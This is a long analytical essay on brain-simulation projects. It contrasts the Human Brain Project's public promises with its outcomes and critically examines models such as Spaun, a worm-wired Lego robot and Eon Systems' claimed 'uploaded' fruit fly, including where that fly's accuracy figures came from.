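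The grant proposal was more cautious than the lecture. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the review that the Commission ordered after the project ended, quotes the proposal's aim to build "an integrated ICT [information and communication technology] infrastructure" for a worldwide research effort, "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The quoted aim gives no date for the emulation. Emulating the brain's capabilities is also a weaker goal than emulating a brain, since a machine could have some of the same abilities without copying neurons. For the simulation work, the proposal described a platform that would combine data into models at several levels, starting with the mouse and working up to the human brain.

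A reader of the proposal could therefore expect shared computing tools by 2023, and some unspecified progress towards a simulated brain. But Markram was still making the stronger claim he had made in 2009. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 retrospective, reports that in the project's first year he said it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. He was running the project at the time, so his statement is hard to treat as an outsider's misreading of the grant.

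### A billion announced, €607 million received

The project received €607 million in total, about three fifths of the €1 billion announced. According to Scientific American, €406 million of this came from the EU. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, which appears to be a mistake. Frégnac wrote in 2021 that Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project together had secured more than a billion euros, but he may have been counting money promised as well as money paid.

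The money was also spread thinly. Laboratories competed for it in each of four phases, and by the end the project had involved 155 institutions in 19 countries. An equal split would have given each institution about €3.9 million over ten years, or €390,000 a year, enough for a small research group. Frégnac says comparisons with the moon landing were common when the Commission was planning its flagships, and these suggest a much more concentrated effort.

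When Mackenzie asked Markram whether he had failed, Markram said he had expected open science to make huge amounts of experimental data available, and had hoped that neuroscientists would quickly agree on standards for sharing it and join the project. He did not blame the €393 million funding shortfall for the absence of the promised simulation. More money might have paid for more experiments, but it would not have made other laboratories share their data.

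### The open letter of July 2014

The revolt began in 2014, when Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut a large block of research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce perception, memory and thought. A network of 18 laboratories left the project as a result. Markram describes the conflict as a dispute over funding for the various parts of the project.

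That July, nine months after the project started, neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter saying that the project was badly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. They asked for a review of its governance and scientific approach, an independent external steering committee, and a rethink of its purpose before the second round of funding. The New York Times' *European Effort for Computer-Simulated Brain Draws Fire* presented the letter as an attack on the project's most ambitious goal, simulating an entire brain by computer, which the signatories considered neither feasible nor transparent.

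Counts of the signatories vary. Scientific American gives more than 150, The New York Times reported hundreds at the time, and Pipa and colleagues write of several hundred. The lower figure may include only those who signed before the letter went out, since open letters often gather names afterwards. The signatories included people who had worked on the project, such as Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist at Göttingen, who left it after signing.

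Many of the signatories may also have had money at stake. Frégnac writes that the project took most of the supranational funding for brain science in Europe, so laboratories outside it had reason to resent it regardless of its merits. Whatever their motives, the critics were right that nobody could simulate a human brain by 2023.

The project's board of directors responded in September 2014 by formally starting mediation. Years later, Markram attributed the dispute to some neuroscientists who "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

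### What the mediators asked for

The mediation committee had 27 members. Scientific American calls them independent specialists appointed by the EU, but according to Pipa and colleagues some came from inside the project, and the board that set up the process was the project's own. The committee reported in March 2015. (Pipa and colleagues print March 2014, before the mediation had begun.) It made recommendations on governance, mostly to do with openness and fairer treatment of partners, and six on science:

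1. Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had.
2. Concentrate on fewer activities.
3. Build a set of complementary models at several scales, together with the computing platforms to run them.
4. Bring cognitive and systems neuroscience into the project.
5. Reserve part of the budget for open calls to outside researchers.
6. Communicate a sharper mission "clearly and faithfully".

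Most of these recommendations imply a fault. A committee has little reason to ask for achievable objectives if the existing ones are achievable, or for faithful communication if the public already has an accurate picture. The third recommendation also replaced the idea of a single model with a set of complementary models, which can be useful without ever combining into one simulated brain.

In February 2015, before the report came out, the board of directors voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee, which included Markram, and replace it with a larger body. Further leadership changes followed between 2016 and 2020.

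Pipa and colleagues say that the consortium carried out the recommendations in full. It introduced "co-design" projects, in which scientists and engineers decided together what a tool had to do before anyone built it. Bringing back cognitive neuroscience was harder. The abrupt change of research groups in 2016 disrupted the work, and the field ended up with a smaller share of money and staff. An open call then attracted strong proposals, and the project settled on four cognitive topics. The panel thinks the later, narrower programme was much more successful than the original.

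The mediation also left the project's purpose unsettled. According to Frégnac, the mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, approved the move towards computing that Markram and Meier had begun. Frégnac thinks neuroscientists lost trust in the project because they saw this move as giving up an essential part of the original scientific ambition. The mediators restored some of the missing neuroscience, but the project was becoming an effort to build research tools.

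### The ten-year assessment

The Commission appointed five outside experts to assess the whole decade, and they finished in July 2024. All five had taken part in the project's periodic reviews. They worked largely from the project's own reports and brochures, the Commission's review documents, and interviews with people inside the consortium. None of the interviewees the panel names wrote the open letter. This closeness to the project makes the panel's praise somewhat less credible, but its criticisms are more persuasive than they would be from an opponent.

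The panel gives the project a lot of praise. It counts more than 3,000 publications, including 2,250 journal articles, along with 92 patent applications and 12 new companies. It considers brain simulation "probably one of the most successful" parts of the project. It also reports that the project exceeded its targets on nine of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those for the number of institutions using its platform. On the other six, the project at best met its targets.

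The criticisms are scattered through the chapters on individual fields:

| Field | What the panel credits | What it criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | Almost 150 articles under one research theme, and large shared datasets | No major breakthroughs in the early years; some studies never connected to the rest of the project |
| Simulation | Models that link several scales; personalised models for epilepsy | Getting from cells up to behaviour is still at an early stage |
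| Neuromorphic computing | Two machines opened to outside users | Both machines existed before the project |
| Brain-inspired AI | Publications in leading journals | Fragmented work with little direct effect on applications |
| Robotics | A platform for connecting brain models to robot bodies | Only partly integrated with the project's brain models |
| Medical data | Tools for sharing patient data within privacy law | Limited use of the main platform |

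The panel also writes that the project's whole-brain models cannot yet represent "functionally meaningful processes such as cognition". This comes close to saying that the project did not fulfil the last clause of the grant proposal, because a model that cannot represent cognition does not emulate the computational capabilities of a brain. The panel does not say this explicitly. In its summary, it describes the project's specific objective as developing a computing infrastructure and concludes that the project delivered one. Both statements are fair to the wording of the grant, but the overall tone would puzzle a reader who remembered only the lecture.

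Frégnac, a member of the project, gave Scientific American a harsher summary in 2023: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Wolf said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, was more sympathetic. He defended gathering data without a hypothesis and thought the project's shift towards shared infrastructure had produced a valuable tool.

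### Atlases, a platform and a trial in epilepsy

The project's brain atlas is probably its most solid product. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, and used differences in how the cells are arranged to draw the borders between regions. They combined the results from several brains into more than 200 maps, each giving the probability that a point belongs to a particular region. The atlas describes anatomy and does not simulate anything, but other scientists can use it to interpret their data. In one study, researchers used the maps to identify which part of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, had lost volume in 73 people with depression compared with 73 healthy volunteers.

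The atlas is available through EBRAINS, the online platform that became the project's main legacy. EBRAINS offers about 160 software tools, more than 1,000 datasets and access to supercomputers. It is uncertain how many people rely on it. Pipa and colleagues give 8,475 "returning users" in their summary, but later warn that the project's figures do not distinguish people who logged in only once. In March 2023, the Commission rejected a €38 million application to continue the platform. It reopened the call that June and then granted the money for work until 2026.

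The project did build cell-level models, though of small parts of the brain. The largest that Scientific American describes is a map of CA1, a part of the hippocampus important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A whole human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons. Several groups also competed to run the same small model of cortex in real time on supercomputers, graphics processors and neuromorphic chips. SpiNNaker, the Manchester machine, was the first to reach real time, and the others later did so too with newer technology.

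The panel's favourite medical result, the Virtual Epileptic Patient, came from much simpler models. This software helps plan surgery for people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. It uses magnetic resonance scans to model the patient's brain as a network of regions linked by nerve fibres. A few equations for each region describe how its activity can switch from normal to a seizure. Doctors record the patient's seizures through electrodes inside the brain, and the software searches for the model settings that best explain the recordings. Regions that the model identifies as likely starting points for seizures become candidates for removal.

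Viktor Jirsa, who leads this work, started a clinical trial called EPINOV in June 2019 to test whether the models make surgery more successful. The trial recruited 356 patients in France. The panel was still waiting for the results in July 2024, so its word "impressive" describes the method rather than any proven benefit for patients. *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain*, an undated article in the Commission's Horizon Magazine, says Jirsa "is working towards" surgeons being able to try out an operation on a virtual copy of a patient's brain.

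If the trial succeeds, it will be a real achievement, but it will lend little support to the original plan, because the model does not represent individual cells, their branches or ion channels. Its smallest unit is a region containing a vast number of neurons. Pipa and colleagues call personalised modelling an "unforeseen" advance. The flagship's best chance of helping patients thus came from a kind of model that Markram had not promised and that did not need the cellular detail he had considered essential.

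Some of the other medical results hardly involve simulation. Horizon Magazine's *Brain gain* (2023) highlights better methods, developed in Milan, for treating people who have lost consciousness, and a technology from Amsterdam that restores some sight to the blind. The Amsterdam device turns camera images into electrical pulses in the part of the brain that handles vision, so the wearer sees patterns of dots. Another group's work on stimulating the spinal cords of paralysed people led to a company, ONWARD Medical. These may be among the most valuable results of the funding, but laboratories could have pursued all of them without a flagship devoted to modelling the brain.

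### "Vision statements"

In 2020, Mackenzie reminded Markram of the lecture and asked if he had failed. Markram replied that his promises were "vision statements". He blamed the media for the gap between the lecture's goal and the milestones in his grants, and said that if he could start the project again, he would do more to counter the hype.

The documents partly support Markram. The grant proposal put infrastructure first and set no date for emulation. Scientists who reviewed the project against its grants were judging it by achievable goals, and it would be unfair to say Markram deceived them about what they were funding.

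The defence is much weaker when applied to what the public was told. Markram himself gave the ten-year figure to an audience that had no grant proposal to compare it with, and he repeated it as director of the Human Brain Project. Journalists who reported it were quoting him accurately. If O'Leary is right that the project needed an extravagant goal to win its funding, Markram also benefited from being taken literally.

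His explanations are also inconsistent. If the ten years were only a vision, he had no need to explain why the brain was late. Yet in the same answer he spoke as if the ten years had been a forecast. He gave reasons for the delay, such as the slow spread of data sharing, and said that the team had passed most of the key milestones and was now "very close" to the goal. Later in the interview he made a better argument, that an ambitious timeline forces a team to work out what a project will require. That is a good reason to put a deadline in an internal plan, but a poor reason to announce one to the public without saying how likely the team is to meet it.

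The list of stated aims makes the slippage easier to see:

| Year | Who stated the aim | Aim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Markram, in his lecture | A digital human brain | 2019 |
| 2012 | The grant proposal | A computing infrastructure, and "ultimately" emulation of the brain's capabilities | None for the emulation |
| 2013–2014 | Markram, as director of the Human Brain Project | A human brain simulated at the level of cells | About 2023 |
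| 2015 | The mediation committee | Concrete objectives, on a smaller number of activities | End of the project |
| 2020 | Markram, for Blue Brain | A first draft of a mouse brain | 2024–2028 |
| 2021 | Blue Brain, according to Frégnac | The project's revised end point | 2050 |

In 2009, a simulation of the human brain was predicted to be ten years away, and it was still predicted to be ten years away when the Human Brain Project started. By 2021, the predicted date was 2050, which is 31 years later than the original deadline of 2019 if both dates refer to the same goal. Blue Brain closed in 2024.

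### Two accounts of the shifting goals

Frégnac's essay is the more critical of two detailed accounts by people who watched the project closely. He was a member of the project and had been attacking it in print since 2014, when he and Gilles Laurent published an article in *Nature* asking where the brain was in the Human Brain Project. He argues that the project's public goal changed from reading the mind and building a complete digital brain to assembling a searchable archive of brain data that users could explore at any scale. Markram called this tool a "neuroscope".

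He also suggests that the deadline was always ten years because that is short enough for funders to expect a result in their lifetimes and long enough for an unexpected technology to rescue the project. If the result does not arrive, the project's leaders can say that they had too little money or that their partners failed to work together. The funders may have spent so much that they can't easily admit a mistake. Frégnac concludes that a project of this kind is "doomed to succeed" whatever it produces, and says that some of the Commission's own officers shared this view.

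This argument is cynical and hard to test, because it predicts a favourable final review whether or not the project deserved one. The 2024 assessment is consistent with it. Frégnac's comparison with other large projects is more useful. The Human Brain Project had no test of success as clear as the moon programme's, which was the safe return of the astronauts, and it had no technology that people already knew would work, as the Human Genome Project did.

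The sociologist Tara Mahfoud studied the project's scientists between 2014 and 2023. *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project* (Mahfoud, 2026), an excerpt from her new book, describes how she spent six months in Markram's laboratory, visited other laboratories in Britain, France and Germany, and attended the project's governance meetings. She had no brain model of her own to defend, though she depended on the project's members for much of what she saw.

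Mahfoud focuses more on the attempt to unify a field than on whether the forecast was right. The project's stated goal was to bring Europe's neuroscientists together, and she contrasts this with the variety of subjects and methods in their community. On this view, the 2014 revolt was about who decides what neuroscience is for, as well as about feasibility. The trigger supports her view, since the 18 laboratories left because their field had been removed. Markram's remark about a "single vision" also supports it, although he meant it as a complaint about his critics.

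Accounts differ even on the original goal of the Human Brain Project. Mahfoud writes that the project set out to build the first large-scale digital infrastructure for brain research. The publisher's description of Mahfoud's *A Brain for Europe* adds that one of the project's goals was a detailed, large-scale simulation of the human brain. Scientific American gives the goal as understanding the brain by modelling it in a computer. The project met the first goal and failed to meet the second, and the third is too vague to judge. Whether the project "achieved its aims" or "failed" therefore depends on which goal the writer has in mind.

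Some of the Human Brain Project's trouble may have been predictable. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, revisits a November 2014 collection of essays in which neuroscientists looked a decade ahead. He concludes, among other things, that governance and clarity of vision matter, and that outsiders can sometimes judge them early on. The project is a good example, because its critics had identified problems with both before it was a year old.

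### Stanford's digital twin

In November 2026 Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced plans for its own model of the human brain. The Transmitter reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. The team will use the data to train a foundation model, a large AI system that learns general patterns from a great deal of data and can be put to many uses.

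The volunteers will be scanned with a powerful magnetic resonance scanner, which tracks blood flow and oxygen to show where the brain is active, and with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce to show when they are active. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute has divided the work into ten campaigns, each adding a different area of mental life to one integrated model. In the first, the volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgments from memory and describe what they experienced.

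The Stanford technical plan has little in common with Markram's. He wanted to build a brain from its parts and see what it did, whereas the Stanford model will learn to predict what a brain does without containing any neurons. However accurate it became, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation. This makes it far easier to build, and also easier to validate because the team can hold back some of the recordings for testing.

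The promises sound more alike. The institute expects its model to be the most detailed in the world, and Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reports the hope of detecting and treating brain disorders sooner. Markram also cited the burden of brain disease to justify his project. The flagship's history is a reason for caution, especially about the medical claim, and Mineault lists the difficulty of turning neuroscience into treatments among the things that have not changed since 2014. But Stanford's five-year timeline is for collecting data, not for producing a finished brain simulation. Hours of scanning and volunteers are easy to count, so by about 2031 anyone will be able to tell whether the team kept that part of its promise.

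Critics have again questioned feasibility, and now usefulness too. Markram's critics objected that nobody could build what he described. A model that predicts brain scans is plainly possible to some degree, so the harder question is what scientists would learn from it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) found neuroscientists divided over whether such models will help anyone understand how brains work. A model could predict scans very well and still be as hard to understand as the brain it imitates. Supporters can reply that an accurate predictor would still be useful to doctors, and would let researchers try thousands of experiments on a computer before choosing a few to run on people.

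Other researchers also have less reason to revolt against the Stanford project. Its money comes from private donors, chiefly the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, with more from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, so it does not obviously compete with other laboratories for public funding. But outsiders may have less to inspect. Because the European project was publicly funded, its critics could petition the European Commission, and an assessment was published at the end. Stanford has declined to say how much its donors are giving.

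## Models shown behaving: Spaun, the worm robot and the "uploaded" fly

Markram expected behaviour to emerge once a model was detailed enough. Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, instead chose the behaviour first and then calculated connections that would produce it. His group described the resulting model, Spaun, in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, published in *Science* in November 2012. Spaun had 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The network that IBM ran on Sequoia the same year had about 200,000 times as many, but Spaun could look at a handwritten digit, recognise it and write it down.

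### Eight tasks for one model

Spaun received images of 28 by 28 pixels and responded by moving a simulated arm that wrote digits. Characters at the start of each trial specified which of eight tasks to do, and the team changed nothing in the model between tasks.

| Task | What Spaun had to do |
|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Reproduce a handwritten digit in the same style |
| Recognition | Identify a digit and write it in Spaun's own default style |
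| Reward learning | Find out by trial and error which of three choices pays best |
| Serial memory | Repeat a list of digits in order |
| Counting | Start at one number and count on by another |
| Question answering | Give the digit at a certain place in a list, or the place of a certain digit |
| Rapid variable creation | Work out a rule from a few example strings and apply it to a new one |
| Fluid reasoning | Complete a pattern such as 1, 11, 111; 2, 22, 222; 3, 33, ? |

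Eliasmith's group calculated most of the connections with a method called the Neural Engineering Framework. Each group of neurons represents a list of numbers, x. The designer gives every neuron i a preferred direction e_i, usually at random, and the neuron fires faster the more closely x points that way:

a_i(x) = G[α_i (e_i · x) + b_i]

Here a_i is the firing rate, G describes how the neuron responds to current, α_i is its gain and b_i is a constant background current. Suppose that the next group of neurons should represent some function of x, such as its square. The computer looks for a number (or list of numbers) d_i for each neuron, called its decoder, so that the sum of all the firing rates times their decoders comes as close as possible to the desired function f(x):

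Σ_i a_i(x) · d_i ≈ f(x)

This is an ordinary least-squares fit. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j in the next group is then

w_ij = α_j (e_j · d_i)

For example, if the sending neuron has a decoder of 0.004, and the receiving neuron has a gain of 2 and a preferred direction of −1, the connection strength is −0.008, which is weakly inhibitory. Nobody measured these strengths in a brain. Biology did inform the model's division into areas such as the visual cortex and the basal ganglia, which help select actions, and the time constants of its neurons and their chemical signals.

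Spaun's ability to do its tasks is not very surprising, because the team had calculated the connections for that purpose. Its success shows that spiking neurons with realistic timing can carry out the design, which is an achievement, but it doesn't show that brains use the same design. Spaun's incidental similarities to people are more interesting. It needed about 0.4 seconds for each step in counting, which is within the human range, and it remembered the ends of a list better than the middle, as people do. The recall result is somewhat weaker evidence, though, because the group had developed Spaun's memory scheme with human recall in mind.

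Spaun could learn which choice brought the most reward, but it couldn't learn a task beyond its original eight. Each simulated second took about two and a half hours to compute. A later version, Spaun 2.0, had about 6.6 million neurons and could follow some new instructions.

### Behaviour as a yardstick

Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued in a 2014 review, *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models*, that large models will be worth the effort only if modellers tie them closely to behaviour and can vary the amount of detail. They were worried about projects that settle on one right level of detail and expect interesting behaviour to emerge from it, a description that fits Blue Brain.

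The main advantage of judging a model by its behavior is that the model can fail. If Spaun wrote a 7 when it should have written a 4, everyone could see the mistake. Nobody could say that IBM's cat-scale network had got something wrong, because nobody had specified what it was supposed to do. Seung and Marder had both complained that Blue Brain lacked a criterion of this kind.

Behaviour alone is a weak test of a brain model. A few lines of ordinary code can repeat a list or count more reliably than Spaun without modelling a brain. Judging a model also requires knowing which part of the system produced the behaviour. This is easy for Spaun, because its designers arranged nearly everything it did and published how. It is much harder for models that combine wiring from a real animal with an artificial body.

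### A worm's wiring in a Lego robot

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, a founder of the OpenWorm project, connected a simulation of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a small wheeled robot built from a Lego Mindstorms kit. Unlike Eliasmith, he took the connections between neurons from a map of a real nervous system.

Each neuron ran as its own small program. When it fired, it sent messages to the neurons it connects to in the worm, weighted by the number of synapses. A receiving neuron added up its messages and fired if the total passed a threshold. When the robot's sonar detected an obstacle ahead, it set off the neurons that sense touch on the worm's nose. The software added up the signals going to the muscles on the worm's left and right sides and used the two totals to drive the left and right wheels.

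The robot stopped and backed away when it came near an obstacle, and it moved forward when Busbice stimulated its food-sensing neurons. He had not written a rule telling it to reverse at a wall. News outlets announced in headlines that a worm's mind was now in a Lego body.

Avoiding walls without a programmed rule is less impressive than it sounds. A worm crawls by passing bends along its body with 95 muscles, and Busbice reduced their activity to two wheel speeds. A two-wheeled robot can go forward, go backward, turn or stop, and all but the first look like avoidance when there is a wall ahead. The demonstration had no rewired control to test how many scrambled worms also avoid walls.

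OpenWorm itself is a volunteer project, begun in 2011, with the more difficult goal of simulating a worm cell by cell so that it behaves like a real one. Sarma, Lee and colleagues reviewed its progress in *OpenWorm* (2018). By then contributors had written a program that simulates the worm's soft body and the surrounding fluid as many particles, and another that generates the nervous system at several levels of detail. The virtual body could swim and crawl, but mainly when the modellers supplied the rhythm for its muscles. These public tools are useful, but they fall well short of a virtual worm whose own neurons control its behaviour.

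In 2024, a team in Beijing built a model that steered a simulated worm's body towards food. The model covered 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and the team had to fit the connection strengths because the connectome doesn't include them.

Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring since 1986, yet progress has been slow. One likely reason, noted by Shiu and colleagues, is that the wiring alone is a poor predictor of how activity spreads in recordings from the worm. This is partly because neurons also signal through chemicals that travel outside the synapses.

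### Eon's fly, in order

Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that hopes eventually to emulate human brains. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video on X. On the left, a virtual fly walked across sand towards slices of banana, stopped to clean itself, walked on and ate. On the right, dots arranged in the shape of a fly's brain flickered.

Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). In a longer text, excerpted by Human Progress, he wrote that the "emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviour.

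On 8 March the chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), calling the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He said it had needed only the graph of connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. He acknowledged in the same thread that Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the model couldn't form long-term memories.

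The headline got more attention than the caveats. Elon Musk replied "wow", and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called the fly a living being. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who had advised Eon privately, was angry. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company ignored his most important advice, which was not to declare that it had uploaded a fly "unless you had damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

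On 10 March, about three days after the video, Eon Systems published a much more careful technical explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the work as an integration of existing brain and body models and lists the main simplifications. It calls the fly "a research platform and a demonstration platform" and never calls it an upload.

### What happens every 15 milliseconds

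The system repeats a loop of four steps, each turn covering 15 milliseconds of the fly's time.

1. The program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg or on the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart, activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. A separate model of the fly's visual system calculates a response to the scene, and the program copies this into the matching neurons of the main brain model.
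2. The brain model, which is Shiu and colleagues' network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body.
4. Software controllers turn those readings into movements of the virtual body, and a physics engine works out the result. The fly is now in a slightly different place, so its senses receive something new.

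The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. In a living fly, descending neurons connect to the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where roughly 15,000 neurons work out the detailed leg movements. Eon's connectome didn't include the cord, so the controllers took its place. They were slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's own, which learned to walk by imitating real flies. (The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. In both accounts, training supplied the walk.)

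The division of labour looks like this:

| On screen | What the brain model decided | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | How active a neuron called oDN1 was, which set the forward speed | The gait, including the order of the legs and the angle of every joint |
| Turning | How active DNa01 and DNa02 were | The leg movements that turn the body |
| Cleaning the antennae | Whether the dust signal reached the antennal descending neurons | The brushing movement |
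| Eating | Whether the sugar signal reached MN9, a motor neuron for the proboscis | The movement of the mouthparts |
| Flickering visual neurons | Very little that affected behaviour | A separate model of the visual system |

Eon Systems admits that the visual activity is "somewhat 'decorative'", because it does not yet substantially influence what the fly does. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the lights on the right of the video came mostly from the visual model. Viewers naturally mistook them for the brain activity that was moving the fly.

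The company also chose by hand the numbers that set how strongly a given amount of sugar drives the taste neurons and how sharply the fly turns for a given amount of activity in DNa01. It says in its post that it made such choices "somewhat arbitrarily". The fly walks past the banana if it turns too weakly and goes in circles if it turns too strongly. Andregg's list of four ingredients left out these numbers and the controllers.

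The timing is also coarse, because each turn of the loop takes 15 milliseconds. In this brain model, a strongly driven neuron passes its signal on after about 5 milliseconds, so a signal can get through about three neurons per turn. A neuron firing 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes per turn. Eon accepts that this may be too slow for some behaviours. It hadn't yet given the body an escape response, although stimulating the neurons that detect an approaching object did activate escape neurons in the version without a body.

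Eon compares its few output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, whose positions are enough to predict roughly where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but it also supports the critics, because a film of a car driving smoothly is much better evidence about the engine and suspension than about the driver.

### What the film could not show

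Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, made this objection at length in an article, arguing that a body that can already balance, walk and groom can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal-looking step, and so hide the brain model's failures. Srinivas Turaga, who works on connectome models at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Within two weeks of the announcement, another group had made a virtual fly walk using a worm's connectome.

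These critics are clearly right about the walking, but less clearly about the rest of the film, because a random network would not be expected to start grooming when dust landed and start eating at the banana. In Eon's fly, the connectome linked each stimulus to the appropriate action, and Shiu and colleagues had already tested parts of both the feeding and the grooming circuits in living flies.

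However, three simple rules could have produced much the same film: eat if there is sugar, groom if there is dust, and otherwise walk towards the stronger taste. Carboncopies adds that the virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at any moment, in which case the brain model never had to choose between actions. A harder test would present the virtual fly with sugar and dust together, or sugar and something bitter, and compare its choices with those of real flies.

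In the published version of the brain model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it. Unless Eon changed this, the model could not have started the fly walking in search of food by itself, and the first step must have come from an input the team supplied or from the controllers.

Outsiders couldn't settle these points, because Eon had released too little. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had published code for the two-year-old brain model but not for its new link to the body. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, told The Verge that the technical post came late and was still not enough to validate the claims. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, pointed out that the simulated fly does not fly, and wanted its behaviour compared with that of real flies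 on clearly defined measures.

One hobbyist tried to rebuild the system out of irritation. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blog post, describes reproducing at least part of it in about three days from Eon's description, which the blogger had not found very helpful. The quick reproduction suggests that the technical post was honest, and that joining the existing parts was a small step compared with making them.

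Some of the criticism was overstated. Aran Nayebi, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the model had the connections between cells but not their neurotransmitters or strengths. The model does use a predicted neurotransmitter for each neuron to decide whether its synapses excite or inhibit, and it uses the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength. Nayebi could fairly have said that neither is a measurement of how strongly one cell affects another.

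### Where "95% accuracy" came from

Andregg gave the fly's accuracy as 91 percent. Wissner-Gross wrote that the earlier brain model had "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour at university, could not work out what the 91 percent meant, and Eon's technical post didn't explain it.

Both figures trace to the 2024 study by Shiu and colleagues, whose model had no body. In that study, 91 percent of the model's 164 tested predictions agreed with experiments. Andregg was therefore crediting his "uploaded fly" with a different system's score, from tests that involved no virtual walking, turning or searching for food.

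The 95 percent figure almost certainly comes from the study's largest experiment. For each of 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding area, the team bred flies in which light would activate that type. They shone the light and watched whether the fly extended its rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. They also ran the model to see whether stimulating the same neurons would make MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the rostrum, fire at all.

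| | Real flies extended the rostrum | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of 106 types (10 + 91), or 95 percent. The other published figures fit this reading. Accuracy on the 58 predictions outside this experiment was 84 percent, which means 49 were correct. Together, that makes 150 correct out of 164, or 91 percent.

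The 95 percent score is less impressive than it sounds because most types of neuron have no effect on the rostrum. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 percent. The model's performance on the 14 types that did have an effect is a better measure. It found 10 of them, with only one false alarm, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included one or two. That is impressive for such a simple model, but the test covered only a yes-or-no question about one movement of one body part.

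The figure changed again when Gizmodo reported that, according to Eon, an AI algorithm could match the firing of the virtual neurons to that of a real fly brain with 95 percent accuracy. Shiu and colleagues had not measured this. They had warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, which is why they stimulated its sugar neurons at a range of strengths.

### Whether uploading comes in degrees

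When The Verge put the criticism to Andregg, he stood by his claim but said the fly "isn't a perfect replica". He said he did not think of uploading as "a binary concept" but as having different levels, and described the fly as something like a minimum viable product, a start-up term for the simplest version worth releasing.

This defence has some merit. The usual definition of an emulation allows for different levels of detail, and a crude one can still be informative. Researchers put a complete fly connectome into a computer, gave every neuron the same simple equation, and saw sugar activate the feeding neurons and dust activate the grooming neurons. Seeing nothing fly-like would have discouraged anyone who hopes to recover a mind from its wiring. Mindplex's writer agreed that "uploaded" was overhype but still found the result encouraging for this sort of reason. It would be fair to count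 it as modest evidence that wiring carries much of the relevant information, at least for reflexes in an insect.

 That evidence dates from 2024, though, and the body added little to it.

A sliding scale of uploads still needs a minimum. If a connectome, a simple neuron equation and a few behaviours are enough for a low-level upload, then Shiu and colleagues' model was already one before Eon gave it a body. So was Busbice's Lego robot, which had a complete connectome, a physical body and a closed loop from sensing to movement twelve years earlier. In that case, Eon's fly was not the first. If the robot doesn't qualify, Eon needs to say what the minimum is and show that its fly reaches it. Eon said in its technical post that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, which would help but should have come before the announcement.

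"Upload" also suggests that a particular individual has moved into the computer, but the model did not come from a single fly. The wiring came from one fly and the body from a scan of another. The visual model is a general template that its makers trained on a task. Carboncopies argues that a system without the memories of a specific animal is a generic model, however detailed it is. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, of the London School of Economics, told The Verge that nobody should ever say "uploaded animal", and described Eon's goal as whole-brain emulation.

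Andregg also told The Verge that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. But "see" is a generous description, because the system's visual activity hardly affects what it does.

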